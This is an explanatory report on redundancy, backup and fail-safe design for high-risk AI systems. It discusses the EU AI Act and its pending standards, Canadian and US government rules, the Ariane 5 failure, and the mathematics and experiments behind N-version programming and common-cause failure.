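# Redundancy, backup and fail-safe requirements for high-risk AI systems

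## What do redundancy, backup and fail-safe mean for a system that has learned its behaviour?

Redundancy, backup and fail-safe design are safety engineering techniques for keeping technical systems from doing unacceptable harm when a part goes wrong. For example, an airliner can keep flying if one of its engines stops, and a hospital has a generator for power cuts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies these ideas to high-risk AI systems, which must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. One way they may achieve this is through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

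The Act treats a system as high-risk either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of a product, such as the vision software of an industrial robot, or because of what people use it for. Most systems in the second group help to decide something about a person, such as whom to interview or who gets a loan. Engineers developed redundancy, backup and fail-safe techniques for machines, and mostly for components that somebody had designed deliberately. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules, and it is not obvious that the same techniques work on it.

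### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when a system stops providing correct service to its user. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

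Suppose a programmer at a bank types the wrong interest rate into the code for savings accounts above a million euros. The wrong rate is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a customer's balance passes a million, the code computes a wrong figure, which is an error that is still invisible from outside the system. The system fails if that figure reaches the customer's statement, but a nightly check can prevent the failure by correcting the figure first.

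The chain also runs upwards, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. Techniques such as redundancy assume that faults will occur and try to break the chain before their effects leave the system. This usually requires a way to detect that something is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that come with a warning (signalled) from those that don't (unsignalled). The warning mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure.

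### Four terms that often run together

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. A car has two separate brake circuits so that if one leaks, the other still works. For a system with learned components, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of adding radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser) to ordinary cameras.

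A backup is something held in reserve to restore or switch to, such as a spare tyre. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) describes one for an AI system, a controller built without AI that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. A backup is thus a kind of redundancy, but it only helps if the switch to it works. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines "failover" as automatic switching to a standby system, typically without human intervention.

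A fallback mode is a reduced or different way of operating. Many cars have a "limp-home" mode that restricts engine power after a sensor fault, so that the driver can still reach a garage. A delivery robot that slows to walking pace when fog makes its object recognition unreliable is also using a fallback mode. The older term "fail soft" is close in meaning. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary as shutting down only the affected, non-essential functions.

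When a fail-safe system fails, it enters a safe state, in which it causes no unacceptable harm and can remain until normal operation resumes. *Machine Learning in Production*, a university course (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), gives the example of a smart toaster with a thermal fuse that cuts the current above a certain temperature, whatever the software is doing. An AI counterpart would be an industrial robot that cuts its own power when its vision system can no longer detect whether a worker is within reach. Neither machine needs a second means of doing its job, which is why engineers would not normally call a fail-safe a form of redundancy, although the AI Act lists the two together.

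Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures all have minor consequences. They use a separate term, fail-halt, for a system whose only failures are halts. A train that comes to a halt satisfies both definitions, but an aircraft whose engines halt in mid-air satisfies only the second. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting operation, and most of the difficulty is in making the interruption safe.

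When the power fails, an electric door lock can either release the door or keep it shut. Lock makers call these behaviours "fail-safe" and "fail-secure". The corresponding terms in computing are fail-open, for a component that lets everything through when it breaks, and fail-closed, for one that lets nothing through. Axis' *Fail-safe vs fail-secure* explains that each suits some doors, since a locked fire exit can trap people, while an unlocked server room leaves critical equipment exposed. Which default is safe depends on what the door is protecting, and from what, and someone has to decide that. A better design can sometimes reduce the conflict between the two. According to HES's *Fail Safe versus Fail Secure*, most electrified door hardware, except magnetic locks, lets people out at all times even if it keeps others from coming in.

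This decision is quite different for the two families of high-risk AI. Safety engineering developed around machines, and ISO/IEC accordingly define harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A robot arm can usually avoid all of these by standing still without power. Recital 75 also includes harm to fundamental rights from erroneous decisions or biased outputs. If a credit-scoring model switches itself off, nobody is physically injured, but applicants are left waiting for an answer, and some may need the money that week. Approving everyone (failing open) or refusing everyone (failing closed) would also cause harm.

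### Random faults, systematic faults and the loss of Ariane 5

Whether a second unit helps depends on the kind of fault it has to guard against. Hardware faults caused by wear, overheating or cosmic rays are random. Nobody can predict when one will occur, and a fault in one unit is little reason to expect another in the unit next to it. Systematic faults come from the design. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause that only a change of design, manufacture or procedure can remove. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of two program threads that wrongly access the same variable at the same moment.

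The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the classic example of a systematic fault in a system whose engineers had prepared for random ones. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran on "hot" standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit at once if the active one failed.

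Both units ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off. The designers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Some 37 seconds after engine ignition began, a value related to that velocity became too large for the software to convert from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. The programmers had identified seven variables at risk of this and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it could not get that large.

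The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The unprotected conversion was the fault. It had lain dormant through every Ariane 4 flight because that rocket's trajectory never produced a large enough value to trigger it. Ariane 5's trajectory activated it in both units together. The standby unit would have been excellent protection against a burnt-out chip, but it gave no protection against this fault, which was bound to stop both units.

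The specification required each unit to stop its processor after any exception (an operation the software could not carry out). Lions traced this to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Switching a unit off and relying on its twin is reasonable if an exception means broken hardware. Here, the rule switched off two units with sound hardware because of an overflow in a number that no longer mattered. The board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best-effort data.

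Avižienis and colleagues hold that identical channels suit physical faults, because hardware components fail independently, while repeatable design faults call for separate designs and implementations. A second team designing its own unit for the rocket might well have protected the conversion. However, the board also found that the specification for the units left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and a second team working from the same specification would have faced the same gap. Separate designs offer much less protection against a mistake in something the designers share.

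### What is different about a learned component

Classical safety engineering mostly tries to avoid faults by understanding a design so thoroughly that few can remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a model's inner workings by experiment and cannot inspect them as they would a design. They prefer to surround the model with guards, backups and diverse replicas. The shortfall in reliability is large. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, says in *making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent performance, whereas a safety-critical system should have an error rate of about one in a billion.

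So learned components need this kind of protection more than designed ones do, but they are also harder to protect. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that tolerating faults depends on well-defined requirements, since otherwise nobody can recognise an error, and that learned components usually lack complete requirements. ISO/IEC explain that the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification when such a component is developed. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input, except in the most trivial applications. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance one must be detected, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

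Burton's substitute is a kind of contract. Let $A(i)$ mean that an input $i$ meets certain assumptions about the operating conditions, and let $G(i, M(i))$ mean that the system's output $M(i)$ satisfies a set of guarantees. The system is safe if

$$\forall i:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)),$$

that is, if the guarantees hold for every input that meets the assumptions. No one can prove this for a realistic system, so in practice the requirement weakens to a probability: among inputs that meet the assumptions, the guarantees must hold at least a stated share of the time. Even that share is only an estimate, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation comes up on a real road.

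Some of the vagueness is avoidable, because developers could specify much more than they do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes the widespread abandonment of requirements engineering (carefully writing down what software must do) to the assumption that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. Developers still could not specify everything, and this changes what "fault" means. In Burton's version of the chain, an insufficiency in the model, perhaps from a gap in the training data, takes the place of the fault, so there may be no broken part or wrong line of code to find. A triggering input exposes the insufficiency, the model gives a wrong output, and a failure follows if later processing does not compensate.

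Failures are also harder to detect. The Ariane units reported that they had failed, but classifiers, as ISO/IEC note, often fail silently, with outputs that are incorrect but confident. A model that mistakes a worker for a crate may give that classification a confidence score of 0.98, and a backup that activates only when the score is low would not take over.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system whose object detector is a neural network. The detector is deterministic, and its response depends only on the current image, so a second copy given the same image will miss the same object. The paper assigns the detector a fixed probability of missing an object, but that probability comes from variation in the images it receives. A second computer running the same model therefore protects against a hardware fault but not against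 the model's own mistakes. Some AI systems, including chatbots, choose their outputs partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. Both copies still contain any weakness in the model.

Two models that developers train separately are a more promising pair, but whether they fail independently is an open question. ISO/IEC describe an approach in which several independently trained models work together, on the premise that they are unlikely to be wrong about the same cases. The same document advises varying the teams, the labelling rules and the training data, which suggests that independent training alone may not be enough. If training data stand in for the specification, two models trained on similar data resemble two teams working from the same incomplete document. That resemblance is worrying after Ariane, but it does not show that the models will fail together.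 How often separately trained models fail on the same input has to be measured, and much of the value of redundancy in high-risk AI depends on the result.

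## What do technical standards and other governments' rules ask for?

The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the engineering to technical standards. The EU has regulated products this way since the 1980s. Legislators write broad "essential requirements" into the law, and committees of specialists work out how to meet them. The committees can revise their methods without changing the law. Resilience to errors and faults is one of these requirements, so the Act doesn't specify how many cameras a surgical robot needs or how quickly a bank's old scoring method must be ready to take over.

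According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft the AI standards. Experts from industry, academia and wider society can join through their national standards bodies.

The Act uses the term "provider" for an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers do not have to follow the standards, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, it counts as a "harmonised standard", and authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. According to a draft standardisation request from the European Commission, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". At the end of 2026,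 no available standard covers robustness, which includes resilience to errors and faults, so a provider can follow every available standard and still have no presumption that its system meets the robustness requirements.

### The European standards so far

The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are late. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives a transition period of two or three years for the high-risk rules. By May 2026, a compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) cited the "delayed preparation of standards", and in July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand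 enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

One standard is finished, EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first to support the Act. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. It specifies a quality management system, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to control its own work. A company that sells hiring software might use it to decide who approves a new version of the model. The standard does not cover how the software should behave when the model fails, which is left to other standards.

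The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), comes closer to that question. It went to public enquiry in May 2026, so it may still change. Under the draft, a provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm they could cause, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. The provider then applies controls, verifies them and evaluates the risk that remains.

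The draft includes a "hierarchy of risk control". In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts removing the hazard by design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar order. A backup usually belongs to the second step, as does a runtime monitor, a component that watches another while it operates and can block or replace its output. Under this order, the maker of a warehouse robot should consider making the robot too light and slow to injure anyone before considering a second camera.

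Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One credit-scoring company might accept a day of outage a year and another only an hour, and perhaps only the second would need a standby system. Leaving the levels open makes sense because no single number would suit both an exam-grading system and a surgical robot. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves them open too. But device makers can consult detailed standards for particular kinds of device, while hiring software has no comparable tradition of standards.

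Providers must take the "state of the art" into account when they judge whether a system is fit for the market, and this is the main check on a lenient provider. The draft defines the term as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If every competing robot has an independent emergency stop, a provider will struggle to justify leaving one out. The check is much weaker where no practice is generally accepted yet, as with backups for models that make decisions about people.

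Standards work has barely begun on robustness, the subject of Article 15(4) of the AI Act, under which redundancy is one way to achieve it. In May 2025, the plan was for a single document, prEN 18229-2, to cover both accuracy and robustness, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute. JTC 21 has since split the two topics. Part 2 now covers transparency, although DIN still lists it under the old title. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is Part 5. DIN lists Part 5 as starting on 4 August 2026 and does not yet describe what it will contain.

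The other standards give an idea of how long Part 5 might take. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that Part 1, on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took another three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, a robustness draft would have had to go out for comment around September 2026, only a month after the project started, to take effect by December 2027. The committee may be able to reuse work from the old Part 2, and the August 2028 date for regulated products is easier to meet. Even so, providers of hiring and credit systems will probably have to make their own case that their systems are robust when the rules begin to apply to them.

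The logging draft could help providers gather evidence. It lists changes in a system's state and in the accuracy of its predictions as events that logs can record. A switch to a backup is a change of state, so a provider with such logs could count how often the backup took over and look at what happened next.

In November 2025 the Commission also promised guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements. The guidelines can explain how the Commission interprets Article 15(4), but they do not bind the courts, and following them creates no presumption of conformity.

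Because so much is left to the standards, it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the discussion. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the standard-setting process. Proposals made to her included publishing the committees' minutes and working documents and improving the representation of societal interests. Her announcement of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), shows that she has now raised transparency with the Commission.

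### What functional-safety standards add

Functional safety deals with equipment that has to work correctly to prevent physical harm, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses the beam. The main general standard, IEC 61508, has detailed rules on redundancy, including a "beta factor" that accounts for common-cause failures. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is an attempt to extend this approach to learned components. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

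The report sorts AI applications by the AI's role in relation to the safety function, which it calls the "usage level", and by how far existing methods can deal with the technology. A factory with a robot arm could have an example of each usage level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A vision model stops the arm when a worker comes near |
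| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model estimates brake wear for diagnosis |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A tool generates the stopping software by itself |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A scheduling model sends the arm near people more often |
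| D | Has no part in the safety function and, because of separation, cannot affect it | A model counts finished parts |

The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. A small decision tree that a person can read in full might qualify. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as extra testing and analysis, that give the technology the properties it needs. Nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods for Class III. The class depends on what engineers can show about a technology, so a model could move to a lower class as methods improve.

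A Class III model at level A1 is clearly the worst combination, and engineers can sometimes avoid it by changing the model's role. Besides a standby controller without AI, the ISO/IEC report describes a supervising component that keeps the model's outputs within fixed limits. Suppose a learned controller proposes a speed for the robot arm. A conventional component measures the distance to the nearest person with a laser scanner and cuts any speed above the limit for that distance. If this limiter can prevent injury on its own, then it is the safety function, and the learned controller drops from level A1 to level C. Engineers can assess the limiter by established methods even if they don't know how to assess the model. This is probably the most useful idea in the report, but it only works if somebody can state the limit in advance.

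ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. A technical specification, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, still showed the series as under development in July 2026.

### How much of this suits hiring and credit?

Some of it transfers easily. Any provider can ask whether a model makes a decision, informs it or only affects the workload of the people who make it. The provider of a credit model can also use the technology classes to ask whether anyone has methods good enough to review the model. Limits on outputs also work outside factories. For example, a bank could stop its model from approving any loan above a fixed multiple of the applicant's income, whatever score the model gives.

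The limiter does much less to protect an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. In the factory, a safety function separate from the robot's work protects people from the robot. A credit-scoring system usually has no such separation, because the decision is both the service and the possible source of harm. Engineers therefore cannot remove the model from the safety function and still use it to make the decisions.

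The numerical targets also presuppose physical hazards. For functions that operate continuously, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and its strictest level allows fewer than one in 100 million hours. An injury such as a crushed hand is obvious, but the wrongful rejection of a job applicant often goes unnoticed because the employer never finds out how that person would have done in the job. Without a reliable count of failures, a provider cannot show that it has met a target.

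The European drafts try to cover more than physical hazards. In the definition that iTeh Standards reproduces from the risk management draft, harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to injury or to such interference. The draft also has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Yet CEN-CENELEC describes the method as "product-safety-focused risk management", and it is doubtful how well that suits harm to rights. If a hiring model puts one group at a slight disadvantage in every decision, there is no single accident whose probability a provider could estimate.

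### Canada and the United States

Two governments' rules for their own use of AI deal more directly with backups or fail-safes. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The effects of a decision are typically brief and reversible at level I, difficult to reverse at level III, and irreversible at level IV.

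At levels III and IV, the department must ensure that "contingency plans and/or backup systems" are available in case the automated system is unavailable. This duty does not apply at levels I and II. The quotation is from the 2019 text, which the Treasury Board has since amended, including in 2023 and 2025.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt a set of minimum practices. One of these, listed under human oversight, is to ensure when practicable that the AI has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". The memorandum does not define a fail-safe. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, for example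 if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

Both rules are a government's instructions to its own departments, so they are easier to change than a statute. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was only about a year old.

| Rule | Who must act | Which systems | Is a backup mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Mainly the provider, public or private | High-risk AI systems | No. Resilience is mandatory, and redundancy is one way to achieve it |
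| Canada's directive (2019 wording) | Federal departments | Automated decision systems at impact levels III and IV | Yes, but a contingency plan can take the place of a backup system |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | High-impact AI | No. A fail-safe is mandatory when practicable, unless waived |

Canada's rule is the firmest of the three, but it applies only when the system is unavailable. If a model keeps running but gives wrong answers, a department could leave a good manual process unused because the system had not stopped working. The American wording refers to harm rather than outages, so it is broad enough to include wrong answers, but it leaves far more to the agency's judgement.

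The rules also place the duty on different organisations. A Canadian department uses the system itself, so it can keep trained officers and paper forms ready. The provider of a credit model can build in a second model or an automatic cut-off, but it can't control how many loan officers the bank employs. When human staff are the backup for decisions about people, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) has to do much of the work.

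## When does running several versions in parallel reduce failures?

Suppose three separately developed programs decide whether a person is within reach of a factory robot. All three receive the same camera image, and a simple component called the voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting, and they call the use of separately developed programs for the same task N-version programming. N-version programming is meant to guard against design faults, which identical copies share, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. How well it works depends on how often the versions are wrong about the same image.

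### The arithmetic of voting

Let each version fail on a share $p$ of inputs. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that knowing one version has failed on an image doesn't change the chance that the others fail on it. The vote is wrong if two or three versions fail. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails while the remaining version works with probability $p^2(1-p)$. All three fail with probability $p^3$. The vote therefore fails with probability

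$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If $p = 0.01$, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 0.0003, which is about 34 times lower than for a single version. The gain grows as the versions improve, to more than 300 times at $p = 0.001$. There is no gain at $p = 0.5$, and above that the majority is wrong more often than a single version.

The formula assumes that the voter never breaks and that two failures always defeat it. The second assumption holds for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers must be the same. If the versions output a distance in metres, two wrong answers may differ, and the voter can at least detect that something is wrong, which helps if the system has a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway signalling in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned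 the signals red if their results differed. Two programs cannot outvote a wrong answer, but this arrangement is dangerous only when both are wrong at the same time.

### Why separately developed versions fail together

Programs written by teams who never talk to each other need not fail independently, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, each new version is a random draw from the programs that developers might write for the task. Every input $x$ has a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on it. A clear image of a person might have a difficulty near zero, while an image of someone half hidden behind a pallet might have a difficulty of 0.4. The average difficulty, weighted by how often each input occurs, is the failure rate of a typical version, so $E[\theta] = p$.

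Now take two versions from teams that had no contact. On a particular input $x$, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. On an input drawn at random, the probability is the average of that square. Since the variance of $\theta$ is $E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If two versions each failed with probability $p$ and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input with probability $p^2$. The actual probability is $p^2$ plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, so it is higher unless every input is equally difficult. This holds even if the teams copied nothing and read different textbooks, because when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the other version is then more likely to fail too.

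The failure rate of a vote is the voting formula with $\theta(x)$ in place of $p$, averaged over the inputs. This rate depends heavily on how the difficulty is spread across them. In each row of this table, a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

| Spread of difficulty | Two versions both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs have θ = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 34 times |
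| 10% of inputs have θ = 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 3.6 times |
| 2% of inputs have θ = 0.5, the rest 0 | 0.5% | 1% | None |
| 1 input in 60 has θ = 0.6, the rest 0 | 0.6% | 1.08% | Slightly worse |

When 2% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5, a vote fails on half of them, or 1% of all inputs, which is the same failure rate as one version. Running two versions and stopping the machine whenever they disagree halves that rate, because both are wrong on only 0.5% of inputs, but the machine also stops on another 1%.

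Extra versions help only with inputs that most versions get right. In the last row, adding more versions would raise the failure rate towards 1.67%, because a majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely in practice. In an example they considered more realistic, versions fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if versions failed independently, but it takes seventeen in their model.

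The model applies equally to trained versions. A "randomly drawn version" is then one of the many models a developer could have trained for the task. Inputs that are rare in the training data may well be difficult for most of them.

### Making the versions different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions made by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The methods might be different programming languages or different testing regimes. The same reasoning gives

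$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, and A and B then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a simplified example, one detector fails on a tenth of night-time inputs, another fails on a tenth of inputs in heavy rain, and neither fails otherwise. Night and heavy rain each make up 10% of the inputs, and it never rains at night. Each detector therefore fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 10,000, but they never fail together.

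Engineers can hope for negative covariance, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. Whatever the covariance, a mixed pair's joint failure rate is guaranteed, on average, to be no higher than the mean of the rates for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. However, if B is much less reliable than A, two versions made by A may still be the better choice.

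When three versions vote, making them by deliberately different methods can increase failures. Suppose that fog, glare and darkness each affect a separate 0.5% of inputs. A version made by method A always fails in fog and glare, one made by B in glare and darkness, and one made by C in fog and darkness. Each version fails on 1% of inputs, but two of the three fail in every condition, so the vote fails on 1.5%. Three versions made by method A would fail on only 1%. Consistent with this, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three system.

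### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each separately write the same program from a single specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests, and every version got a different set so that the screening would not filter out shared faults.

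The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a version's 241 results differed from the reference program's.

The programs were individually very reliable. The average failure rate was about 0.0007, and the worst version failed on just under 1% of inputs. Six versions never failed. (Accounts differ on this: Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a repetition with AI-written programs, imply that only three did, but the original table shows six.)

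Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would be about 127 such inputs if the versions failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The faults behind these failures were often subtle. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and some students did this by checking whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees. More than one student forgot that the points are also in line if the angle is 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second failed. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults they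 described. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave similar answers, as one would expect if the difficulty comes largely from the problem itself.

### The dispute over what it meant

Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They thought the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They argued that a rigorous process like the one at their own university, UCLA, would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. In one UCLA experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

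In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions had lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The UCLA group's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programs little room to differ. The low number of identical faults proved little, because a voter compares the programs' outputs, not their code.

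Their own data show that shared faults and shared failures can be only loosely related. Four versions contained the same mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, yet this made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Other faults had nothing obvious in common but still made versions fail on the same input.

The critics may well have been right that a better process reduces coincident failures, but they had not tested independence statistically. In a later NASA-led experiment, a team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 versions from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson therefore had a much stronger case on independence, though they claimed only that it did not hold for the problem they had studied. Their tenfold excess of coincident failures may not hold for other software, because it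 comes from 27 short programs written mostly by students with little professional experience.

### Can several versions still be worth the money?

Voting reduced failures in the Knight–Leveson experiment, even though the versions shared some failures. *N-version Design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that the average failure rate for all possible groups of three was about 19 times lower than the average for single versions. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been more than 600 times lower. A safety case that assumed independence would have overstated the improvement by a factor of more than 30. Despite the better average, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

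A developer can spend the same budget on three ordinary versions or one very good one. Hatton (1997) concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* that several diverse versions are more reliable and, in the long run, cost-effective, especially where failures are expensive.

Littlewood and colleagues replied that this argument depends on the gain from voting increasing as the individual versions get better. The Knight–Leveson data partly support that assumption. Removing the ten least reliable versions raises the gain from 19 times to 59 times, although it falls to 7 times at one point as they are removed. The NASA data suggest the opposite. That team ran the same 20 programs in six simulated environments, some with failed sensors. The gain ranged from about 2 times to 64 times and was smallest where the individual versions were most reliable. Hatton's conclusion may hold for many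 projects, but a developer cannot know in advance whether it holds for a particular one.

Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing's objection probably applies even more to learned components, whose requirements are usually incomplete. On the other hand, training another model on existing data usually costs much less than hiring another team of programmers, but the cheapest extra version is also likely to be the most similar to the first.

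### The beta factor

Engineers often have to estimate shared failures before they have any operating data. The beta factor in IEC 61508, written $\beta$, is the share of a channel's failures that they assume will hit all channels at once, where a channel is one of the parallel units. If the remaining failures are independent, a two-out-of-three system fails with a probability of roughly

$$\beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2.$$

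With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the failure probability is about 0.0008, of which shared failures contribute 0.0005. The improvement over one channel falls from a factor of 34 to a factor of 13. This factor cannot exceed $1/\beta$, here 20, however reliable the channels become.

The standard's scoring method for hardware gives credit for measures such as physically separating the channels and using different technologies. This makes sense for circuits, which often fail together from causes in their surroundings, such as heat or a voltage surge. But identical copies of a deterministic vision model make the same mistakes on the same image even in separate cabinets, so $\beta$ is 1 for those mistakes, whatever the hardware score.

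The benefit of running different versions in parallel depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, an input's difficulty $\theta$ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it, and $p$ is the average difficulty. When one version fails, a second also fails with probability $E[\theta^2]/p$. If all other inputs have zero difficulty, this probability is 10% when a tenth of the inputs have a difficulty of 0.1, and 50% when 2% of them have a difficulty of 0.5. A single version fails on an average of 1% of inputs in both cases, so testing one version would not reveal the difference.

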